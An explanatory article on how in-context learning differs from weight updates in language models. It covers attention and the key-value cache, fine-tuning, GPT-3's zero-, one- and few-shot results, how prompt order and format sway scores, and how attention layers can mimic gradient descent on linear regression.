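# In-context learning and weight updates in the evaluation of language models

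## What changes and what stays fixed when a model reads examples

A large language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training and stored in the model's file. Someone who wants better answers can train the model further, which changes the weights, or give it more helpful text, which does not. In-context learning is a change in performance on a task that comes from the text while the weights stay fixed. The term spread with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, prompting changes only the context and the activations (the intermediate results of the computation).

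A model's score can rise between two runs because its weights changed, because the prompt changed, or by chance, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

### One prompt, one forward pass

Take a prompt with three labelled film reviews and a fourth to label:

```
Review: A warm and funny family film. Label: positive
Review: Two hours of noise. Label: negative
Review: The cast is superb. Label: positive
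Review: I walked out halfway through. Label:
```

The labelled reviews are demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task placed before the test question. This test is called 3-shot because it has three demonstrations, and it would be zero-shot if it had none. To get an answer, the evaluator can compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and take the more probable word.

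Those two probabilities come out of one forward pass, a single computation from input to output. It uses the weights much as a formula uses its coefficients, and leaves them as they were. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how this goes in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Software splits the prompt into tokens, about 45 here, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 126 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In every layer, components known as attention heads let each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. A head multiplies the vector x of each token by three weight matrices:

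q = xW_Q,  k = xW_K,  v = xW_V

The results are the token's query, key and value. For token i, the head scores token i and every earlier token j by q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. A token therefore draws most heavily on the tokens whose keys match its query. A fourth matrix then transforms the head's output. At the last position, the colon after the fourth "Label", the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

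The matrices used to compute the queries, keys and values are weights, so they are the same for every prompt. The queries, keys and values are activations, which the model computes from the prompt it is given.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found that information from the demonstrations gathers at the label words in the early layers, and that the final prediction draws on it there. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced this process in more detail in three models of three to four billion weights. Their prompts resembled the one above, but used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" so that the models could not have memorised which label went with which kind of sentence. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment, say) into the vector at the label that follows it, where it works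 as a key. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the last sentence with those keys and copy out the labels that match.

The evidence comes from interventions on the activations. In one experiment, Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence of the opposite class but kept the label. On prompts with six demonstrations, this moved the model's preference between the two labels by 2.87 nats, a factor of about 18 in the odds. They then ran the original prompt, replacing only the keys at the label tokens in nine upper layers with those from the altered prompt. This alone moved the preference by 2.35 nats. A replacement sentence of the same class moved it by 0.08 nats.

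Repetition also mattered a good deal. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per label, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. A label that occurred only once, as "negative" does in the film prompt, still worked if the others repeated. These percentages may not apply to the film prompt, though, because "positive" and "negative" are ordinary words. Gao and Gao found that with meaningful labels, part of the model's preference follows the meaning of the words and bypasses this circuit. A model might therefore label the fourth review correctly without any demonstrations.

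### What the session keeps

To generate each new token, the model uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The software stores these in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them every time. According to Gao and Gao, the information the model took from the demonstrations is in this cache, in the entries for the label tokens.

The cache grows with the length of the prompt. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size for Llama-3-70B as 327,680 bytes per token (2 vectors, key and value, × 80 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes). The film prompt would take up about 15 megabytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's 140 gigabytes of weights. At a million tokens, the cache reaches 328 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the weights, which remain unchanged. Other designs need less memory per token. *Minima-KV* (2026) gives 65,536 bytes per token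 for Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of the 64 layers keep this kind of cache. The other layers keep a separate running state for each sequence, which also belongs to the session and not to the model file.

The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that the model can use when producing its next output. A session is a period of use or testing over which the context, or some other state, carries forward. Deleting the cache mid-session only causes a delay, because the model can recompute it from the same weights and text, apart from rounding differences. But if the three reviews are deleted from the context, the next forward pass has no trace of them, and the weights file on disk is byte-for-byte identical to what it was before the session. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories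 but cannot form new long-term ones.

Chat products seem to remember more than this because of the harness, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools and keeps its notes or memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model retains nothing between calls, so anything a second request needs from the first has to go into the new prompt. The harness usually adds this information without showing the user. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, when Anthropic's Claude appears to recall a user from an earlier chat, it draws on a separate database of stored chat information.

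### One fine-tuning step on the same reviews

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. Suppose a developer uses the three labelled reviews for this instead, one at a time and with no other examples in view. Say the model gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. The loss on each is minus the natural logarithm of that probability: 0.22, 0.92 and 0.36, which average 0.50. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how this average would respond to a small change in each weight. One step of gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

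w' = w − η∇L(w)

Here L is the average loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is a small number that sets the step size. To test the result, the developer gives the model the fourth review alone. The input no longer includes the three reviews, so any effect they have must come through slight changes to the model's billions of weights.

If the developer saves w' in place of w, everyone who later uses the file gets the shifted numbers, even people with no interest in films, because all prompts run through the same matrices. One step on three reviews would probably do little good or harm, but many steps can do a lot of either. In 1989, researchers reported that training a network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before, which is now called catastrophic forgetting.

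LoRA, a common way to train fewer weights, freezes the original matrices. For each matrix it adapts, it trains a pair of thin matrices, and the forward pass adds their product to the original. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a pair of width 8 holds 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The original file can stay unchanged on disk, with the additions in a small second file. This still counts as a change of weights, because the additions act on every prompt, whatever is in the context.

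### Scores with and without state

Write w for the weights and s for the state, meaning everything that carries over from one step to the next outside the weights: context, notes, stored memories. A(w, s) is then the expected score of weights w with state s on a given set of tasks, or the effective ability of the pair. It is an expectation because models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so that one run gives only one draw. The test question, and any instructions that every run shares, do not count as state; "empty" means that s holds nothing. Two differences follow:

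context gain = A(w, s) − A(w, empty)

weight gain = A(w', empty) − A(w, empty)

Suppose a model labels 70% of reviews correctly without demonstrations, 85% with the three demonstrations in its context, and 78% after fine-tuning, without demonstrations. The demonstrations add 15 points and fine-tuning adds 8. If the fine-tuned model scores 86% with the demonstrations, the total improvement is 16 points. This is less than the sum of the two separate gains, 23, because the demonstrations add only 8 points to a model that training has already adapted to the task. Comparing the 86% with the original 70% and attributing the whole difference to fine-tuning would therefore double its apparent effect.

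The state has to include details that look trivial. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that the 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 reached 88.5% accuracy when its prompt contained a negative film review followed by a positive one. With the same two reviews in reverse order, it reached 51.3%, close to guessing. The weights and examples were identical, so a context gain is specific to one particular s, including the order of the examples.

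Some experiments measure both gains on the same material. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on twenty facts, one after another, then tests it on questions without the facts in its prompt, so that any gain must be in the weights. It compares the trained model with the original model, which has the relevant fact in its prompt. In the notation above, the trained model yields A(w', empty) and the original model yields A(w, s).

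For a system that changes as it works, the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that act through tools over many steps), supplies a general formula. At each stage an update rule U takes the current weights, the current state and some new experience e, such as a record of tool calls or feedback on a failed attempt, and returns new weights and a new state:

(w', s') = U(w, s, e)

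With frozen weights, this becomes U(w, s, e) = (w, s'), and only the state changes. The benchmark uses s for what the harness retains between tasks, parts of which it then puts into the context. Here, s also includes the context. The film prompt is an example of the frozen case, where e is the three labelled reviews. The weights and state can also change together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to update the weights of agents that were already adapting through their context. The overall average rose with every context-management method it tested.

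### How long a change lasts

The three film reviews affect the model only until the context ends, and definitions of learning differ on whether so brief a change counts. *Transformer* uses the word only for weight updates. Behrouz and colleagues also count adaptation to the context, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces this idea, under the name "fixed-weight learning", to work from the early 1990s. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that the process fits the mathematical definition of learning, but in his experiments it generalised to unseen tasks only to a limited degree.

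A change can outlast the context if the harness saves information elsewhere. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts on its past work, and corrections to it, in an external memory. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. Across the experiments, the memory also led to solutions for 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. A tester who cleared the context between tasks but overlooked the memory would have seen performance keep improving even though the weights stayed the same.

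The harness usually saves text, but it can also save activations. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes storing the key-value cache of each session as long-term memory for a personal assistant. It gives a cache size of 131,072 bytes per token for Llama-3.1-8B, so a 10,000-token session would take 1.3 gigabytes, compared with tens of kilobytes for the plain text. A saved cache also works only with the weights that computed it, because different weights would have produced different keys and values.

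A change in the weights lasts as long as someone keeps the changed file. Some models take gradient steps during a test, and the tester may discard the altered weights afterwards. Weight changes are also much harder to undo than changes to stored notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, observes that an operator can delete a record from a store but cannot remove a fact from a weight matrix in the same way, and that weight updates leave no record of what caused a shift. An evaluator who suspects that stored notes inflated a score can erase them and rerun the test with the same weights, but one who suspects a weight update needs a copy of the old weights for the rerun.

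## GPT-3's zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot tests

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used prompts like the three-review prompt to test GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets, varying the number of demonstrations in its context without updating its weights. The usual definitions of the K-shot settings come from this paper.

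### The four settings

Brown and colleagues distinguished four ways of preparing a model for a task. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The few-shot setting puts K demonstrations in the prompt, with no weight updates. The one-shot setting uses a single demonstration and a plain-language description of the task, and the zero-shot setting uses only the description. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work, so its zero-, one- and few-shot scores all come from the same weights.

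K, the number of demonstrations, was usually between 10 and 100 because that was how many fit in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew K examples at random from the dataset's training portion. Where a dataset had separate development and test questions, they tried a few values of K on the development questions and used the best one for the test. Larger values usually did better, but not always. "Few-shot" therefore covers a range of conditions, and a few-shot score is hard to interpret without knowing K.

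A model can also fail a zero-shot test despite having the skill, because the prompt doesn't show what form the answer should take. In LAMBADA, for example, the task is to predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be exactly one word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one example passage laid out as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and 86.4% with several. The score may have dropped with one example because the model needed several to recognise the pattern.

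### What the demonstrations added

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge), % | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage), F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge), % | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to), % | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| Removing random symbols from a word, % | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

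F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, and a perfect match scores 100. The context gain was 3.5 points on CoQA and 6.9 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA gain is a little uncertain because the few-shot score of 71.2% comes from the official test server, while the zero-shot and one-shot scores come from the development questions. In 2020, the few-shot score was higher than those of the fine-tuned models that answered without looking anything up.

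The other rows show how much the gain depends on the task. Demonstrations barely improved GPT-3's score on Winograd. On the symbol task, which involves turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession", GPT-3 failed on nearly every word without demonstrations and solved two in three with them. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 probably learned such artificial tasks at test time, whereas its ability to translate must have come from training. They chose their terms to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from a few-shot prompt or recognises one it already knows, and suggested that the answer may differ from task to task.

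### Why the curves steepen with size

Brown and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the symbol task against K for models of several sizes. They called these plots learning curves, although the models take no gradient steps. In the notation of the previous section, each curve shows how A(w, s) changes as demonstrations are added to s while w stays fixed. The curves were steeper for larger models, and most other tasks followed the same general trend. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster.

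Their explanation starts from the training text, in which a single passage often repeats the same small task, such as a series of sums or a list of translated words. A model that picks up the pattern from the first few items predicts the later ones better, so training builds this ability into the weights. Because larger models can hold more such skills, Brown and colleagues expected them to make better use of demonstrations. The curves are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. It also helps explain why the fill-in-the-blank format that raised GPT-3's LAMBADA score by 10 points lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. Demonstrations can indicate which operation the tester wants, but the model's weights must still enable it to carry out that operation.

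The same split appears in newer models. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested them on arithmetic with altered rules, where ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano started near that level and improved steadily until about 32 demonstrations. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, scored 17.4% with no demonstrations and 19.4% with either eight or 64.

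### Hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

By 2024, some context windows held 128,000 tokens or more, and researchers could extend the curves well past K = 100, as Agarwal and colleagues did that year in "Many-Shot In-Context Learning". According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), they and others found that many-shot prompts substantially outperformed few-shot prompts on various tasks.

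*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of adding demonstrations on five datasets in which a model sorts short texts, such as questions to a bank, into as many as 151 categories. For a version of Llama-2 7B with an 80,000-token window, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. The largest gain in the study was 50.8 points. Part of the reason is probably that ten demonstrations leave at least 141 of 151 categories without an example. The model also seems to look up relevant examples more than it works out a general rule. Accuracy hardly changed when most demonstrations were prevented from drawing on one another and only the test question could draw on all of them.

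Stronger models gained less from additional demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations of the 151-category task, and accuracy levelled off early. Some of the improvement came from the models giving fewer answers that were not on the list of categories. On image datasets, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving for longer. Its scores rose roughly log-linearly on nine out of ten datasets, meaning that each doubling of K added about the same number of points. GPT-4o also improved on most of them, but less steadily.

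For the models of 2025 and 2026, how much demonstrations help depends a lot on whether training has already covered the task. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared 8 demonstrations with 250 or 400 on three familiar benchmarks. With more demonstrations, the score fell from 86.3 to 82.3 on MATH500 (competition mathematics), rose from 94.5 to 95.1 on GSM8K (school mathematics), and fell from 57.1 to 56.7 on GPQA (graduate-level science). The longer prompts also led to more answers in the wrong format. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples did not improve the mathematical reasoning of strong open models and mainly showed them how to format the answer.

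Accuracy still rises with more demonstrations on unfamiliar tasks, as it did for GPT-3. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to name the fruit word two steps to the right in an artificial graph, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, passed 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, and stronger models generally benefited substantially from the demonstrations.

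Long prompts can also lower scores. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that scores rise and then decline as the number of examples grows, with a sharp drop beyond 900. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding more good demonstrations helped at first but eventually pushed the score below that of a prompt with none. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested demonstrations that include the reasoning behind each answer. Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without an extended reasoning stage, sometimes got worse at mathematics as they added more demonstrations. Qwen3-14B, which reasons before answering, improved from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry problems when the number of demonstrations rose from 16 to 128, and its reasoning became about a quarter shorter.

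How much a larger K helps depends on the task. A thousand demonstrations may be worth including for a new task with many possible labels, while even eight may not be for a familiar mathematics benchmark.

### Why K has to match

Suppose a rival model scores 68% on TriviaQA with no demonstrations. (The rival is invented.) It trails GPT-3's few-shot 71.2% by 3.2 points, but it leads GPT-3's zero-shot 64.3% by 3.7. The first comparison mixes two differences:

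A(rival, empty) − A(GPT-3, s)
= [A(rival, empty) − A(GPT-3, empty)] − [A(GPT-3, s) − A(GPT-3, empty)]
= 3.7 − 6.9 = −3.2

Only the first bracket compares the two sets of weights under the same conditions. The second is GPT-3's gain from context, and a table that listed 68 beside 71.2 would include that gain in the comparison, to the rival's disadvantage.

Two models compared at K = 0 may compare differently with demonstrations, because some models gain more from them than others. In *FewMMBench* (2026), which tests models on images and text, four or eight demonstrations made little difference to models that had already had instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests), and sometimes lowered their scores slightly. Some base models without that tuning gained more than ten points. A tuned model may therefore have a large lead over a base model at K = 0 and a much smaller one at K = 8.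 To compare two models in general, a tester needs scores for both at several values of K. Letting each model use its own best K is also fair, provided the tester chooses it on separate questions and reports it.

### Choice, order and format

Two prompts with the same K can still produce very different scores, as the two swapped film reviews in the previous section did. Four reviews can be ordered in 24 ways, and *Calibrate Before Use* found that reordering alone could move the score of GPT-3's 2.7-billion-weight version between 54.3% and 93.4%. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found the same sensitivity to order across several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Larger models were less sensitive, but only on some tasks. Across different orders, the full GPT-3's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points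 on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

*Calibrate Before Use* traced much of this to three biases. The model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near the prompt's end, and words that were common in its training text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-weight model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. These biases mostly shift the probabilities of all test items in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive. A threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy, so the model could tell most of the reviews apart even though the prompt had pushed them all towards "positive".

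The remedy in that paper, contextual calibration, estimates the model's bias toward each label by having it label a meaningless input such as "N/A" after the same demonstrations. An unbiased model would give each of two labels 50%. If the model instead gives "positive" 61.8% and "negative" 38.2%, the tester divides later probabilities by these numbers. A review rated 60% positive then scores 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so its label changes to negative. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and reduced the spread between prompts, but Lu and colleagues still found high variance when they applied it to every order of their examples.

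Prompt layout also affects scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only details such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a word like "Passage". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the widest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

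Newer models are steadier, but their scores still depend on the prompt. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, most released since 2024, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. On average, scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points between sets and 2.0 between orders of the same set. For GPT-5 Nano, the only closed model they tested, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 against 2.0). *Brittlebench* (2026) found that frontier models are still sensitive to rewording, in much the same way as smaller open models. Changes that preserved the meaning lowered average performance by up to about 21%.

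Some of this sensitivity may be run-to-run noise. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) measured that noise by running some prompts twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 6.8% of the test images when the labelled example portraits changed, and on 1.5% when the prompt stayed the same. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 11.4% and 9.1%, so the change of examples explained little of its instability.

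When the task is sorting texts into categories, a large K partly averages these effects away. Bertsch and colleagues found that reshuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many answers as reshuffling ten. But the order has to be random. When they grouped 1,169 demonstrations by category, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. For problems with written-out reasoning, Chung and colleagues found that scores instead varied more between orders as K increased.

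### Why more test questions do not remove the error

Testers usually reduce uncertainty by adding questions. This works for errors that differ from question to question, such as an unusually hard item, because they tend to cancel out. But if every question follows the same four reviews, and those reviews bias the model towards "positive", the bias affects every question. Adding questions then gives a very precise estimate of how the model does with those four reviews, but not of how it does with four reviews in general. That is enough if the claim concerns one particular prompt, such as the one inside a product.

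To a first approximation, a score from M randomly drawn sets of demonstrations and n test questions has the variance

σ_set² / M + σ_item² / n

where σ_set is the standard deviation between sets and σ_item is the standard deviation of the result on a single question. Take 2.3 points for σ_set, the average from Li and colleagues, and a model that gets 80% of questions right, which makes σ_item 40 points. (The 2.3 is rough, since it averages over very different models and tasks.) The standard error is then:

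| Sets of demonstrations | Test questions in total | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.9 |

Dividing 500 questions among ten sets of examples gives a better estimate than asking 50,000 questions with one set, and it takes a hundredth as many questions. A tester who used only one set might not notice the problem, because a margin of error calculated from the questions alone would be about 0.4 points either way, which is much too small.

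Giving both models the same demonstrations does not solve this, because a prompt that suits one may not suit the other. Lu and colleagues found one order of the demonstrations that gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Across all 24 orders, the scores of the largest GPT-3 and its 2.7-billion-weight version had a rank correlation of only 0.05. Sclar and colleagues found that when LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one prompt format, another format reversed the result by at least two points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so an evaluator could have reported a significant advantage for either model by choosing the format.

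Brown and colleagues avoided much of this error by drawing new demonstrations for nearly every question. Each draw still biased the answer, but the biases differed between questions and largely averaged out. The prompt layout stayed the same, so any error from it remained. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* reports that many-shot studies usually draw one random set and use it for every question. This saves computation because the software can reuse one key-value cache. In their main experiments, Bertsch and colleagues instead averaged over ten random shuffles of the training data. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, their budget allowed only one run at each K, so the exact shape of those two curves is less certain.

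## How a transformer with fixed weights can fit a regression line

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training. This is hard to settle for a language model because nobody can compare a task with everything in the training text. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers on numerical problems they made themselves, especially linear regression, so that they know which tasks the model has seen and what the best possible answer is. For one simple kind of attention layer, they can also write down weights that make a forward pass give the same prediction as a step of gradient descent.

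### Training on random linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer of the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, on prompts of this form:

x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, x_k, y_k, x_query

Each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and its y is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its own coefficient. The 20 coefficients stay the same within a prompt and change from one prompt to the next. If x were a single number, the coefficient would be the slope of a line through the origin. The coefficients are not in the prompt, so only the example pairs show how to get the last y from its x.

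At each of 500,000 training steps, the model received 64 new prompts, none of which contained text, and a gradient update adjusted its weights to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Garg and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the model on new functions.

The standard method is least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the pairs. Because the data contain no noise, 20 pairs are enough to find the 20 coefficients exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

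Memorised functions can't explain this. The model was trained on 32 million sets of coefficients, and using the closest of them for each test prompt would leave an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on only 10,000 sets, where the closest match would leave an error of about 0.5, and it did nearly as well. Training must have put a procedure for estimating coefficients into the weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, call this "learning a learning algorithm". By their definition, least squares is also an in-context learner, since it takes examples and a query and returns a prediction. The transformer differs in that its procedure was learned in training rather than designed by a statistician.

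The procedure only approximates least squares. When Garg and colleagues tripled every x, the error after 40 pairs rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have been exact. Tripling the coefficients instead raised it only to 0.028. When the examples and the query came from different regions of the input space, the error after 40 pairs was just 0.004. A method that relied on the nearest example would have done much worse in that case.

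The same approach worked for functions that are harder to fit. On small decision trees, a transformer trained for that task had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples. XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when given only the signs of the inputs, which are all these trees depend on. On functions computed by small neural networks, the transformer reached an error of 0.17 in one forward pass over 100 examples. A network of the same shape, trained from scratch on those examples, reached the same error after many weight updates.

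### One attention layer, one gradient step

Take the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the query 4. The pairs lie on the line y = 2x, so the right answer is 8. To fit a slope b by gradient descent, one can start with b = 0 and use the loss

L(b) = ½ Σ (y_i − b x_i)²

A gradient step of size η changes the slope to

b' = b + η Σ (y_i − b x_i) x_i

At b = 0, the sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28. With a step size of 1/14, the new slope is 2 and the prediction is 8. With a step size of 0.05, the new slope is 1.4 and the prediction is 5.6.

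The prediction can also be written without the slope. Starting from b = 0, it equals

b' x_query = η Σ y_i (x_i · x_query)

This has the form of an attention head's output, which is a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Suppose that the key of each example is its x, its value is its y, and the head skips the softmax. This variant is known as linear attention. For the query 4, the head then computes:

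| Pair | Key × query | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 | 8 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 | 32 |
| (3, 6) | 3 × 4 = 12 | 6 | 72 |

The products add up to 112. If the head's output matrix multiplies this sum by 1/14, the result is 8, and if it multiplies it by 0.05, the result is 5.6. These are the predictions after the gradient step.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) built a gradient step from a chain of transformer layers in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) did it with a single layer in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. In the single-layer version, each example is one token that holds both x and y. The query and key matrices pick out x, the value matrix picks out y, and the output matrix holds the step size. If the next prompt contains three pairs on the line y = −5x, with the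 same x values as before, the same matrices turn the query 4 into −20. Neither slope is stored in the model's file. The examples affect the prediction only through the sum of y_i x_i, which was 28 for the earlier prompt. Some language models have linear-attention layers that keep such a sum as a running matrix.

Additional layers can take additional steps. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the layer also subtracts from each label the part that the new slope explains. With a step size of 0.05, the labels 2, 4 and 6 shrink to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. A second layer with the same weights uses these remainders to add 0.05 × (0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 + 1.8 × 3) = 0.42 to the slope, which brings it to 1.82 and the prediction to 7.28. Two steps of gradient descent would give the same numbers, but would store the intermediate slope as a weight, while the transformer stores the shrunken labels as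 activations.

The step size is also fixed. One fourteenth is ideal for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 because their squares add up to 14. For the pairs (10, 20), (20, 40) and (30, 60), which lie on the same line, the layer would compute a slope of 2,800/14 = 200 instead of 2. A step size that suits one range of inputs can fail badly in another, which may partly explain why Garg and colleagues' model did so poorly with tripled inputs.

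### Which procedure training finds

Training won't necessarily find suitable weights just because they exist. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) make this point about constructions in general in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, and von Oswald and colleagues make it about the construction by Akyürek and colleagues.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces the weights they had constructed. They trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems, with ten pairs per prompt and ten numbers in each x, and compared it with one gradient step whose size they had tuned on 10,000 such problems. The two had the same error, even on inputs outside the training range, where both got worse quickly. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices closely matched the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway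 between the two sets did equally well. This one layer therefore computes a gradient step. The matching weights are much stronger evidence of this than similar predictions would be, because different procedures can give similar predictions.

Deeper trained transformers, with two and five linear-attention layers, had lower errors than two and five steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as a coefficient moves. In the example, the curvature is 14, and its reciprocal is the ideal step size. With 20 coefficients, the curvature differs from one direction to another, so a single step size is too large for some directions and too small for others. Ahn and colleagues found that transformers can learn preconditioned gradient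 descent, which rescales the gradient to account for these differences. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature itself, rather than gradient descent. So even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm the trained model runs.

The match also gets worse as the model becomes more like a real transformer. Softmax weights add up to one, so a softmax head with the values 2, 4 and 6 produces an average between 2 and 6, rather than a sum, before its output matrix rescales it. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a layer with one softmax head could not match a gradient step. Two heads that partly cancel each other came much closer, but still had trouble reaching the same error.

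Another difference is that text doesn't put each question and its answer in one token. When von Oswald and colleagues gave x and y separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to copy each y next to its x in the first layer and take a gradient step in the second. It matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and needed about ten times as much training.

### Context as a change to the next weight matrix

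The results so far concern models trained on regression. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a more general result that holds for any prompt and any weights, trained or untrained. It uses the transformer's feed-forward network, which the attention formulas leave out. After the attention heads combine information from different tokens, this small network processes each token's vector separately, first multiplying it by a weight matrix W.

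Let A(x) be the attention output for the token x without any context, and A(x) + ΔA the output with context. (This A is a vector, unrelated to the effective ability A(w, s).) With context, the matrix produces

W(A(x) + ΔA) = W A(x) + W ΔA

To get the same result without the context, one needs a change M to the matrix such that (W + M) A(x) equals this sum. The terms W A(x) cancel, which leaves

M A(x) = W ΔA

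One solution is

M = (W ΔA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

because A(x)ᵀ A(x) is the squared length ‖A(x)‖², which cancels the denominator. The formula works whenever A(x) isn't zero. M is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. Everything after W receives the same numbers as before, so the output of the block is the same too.

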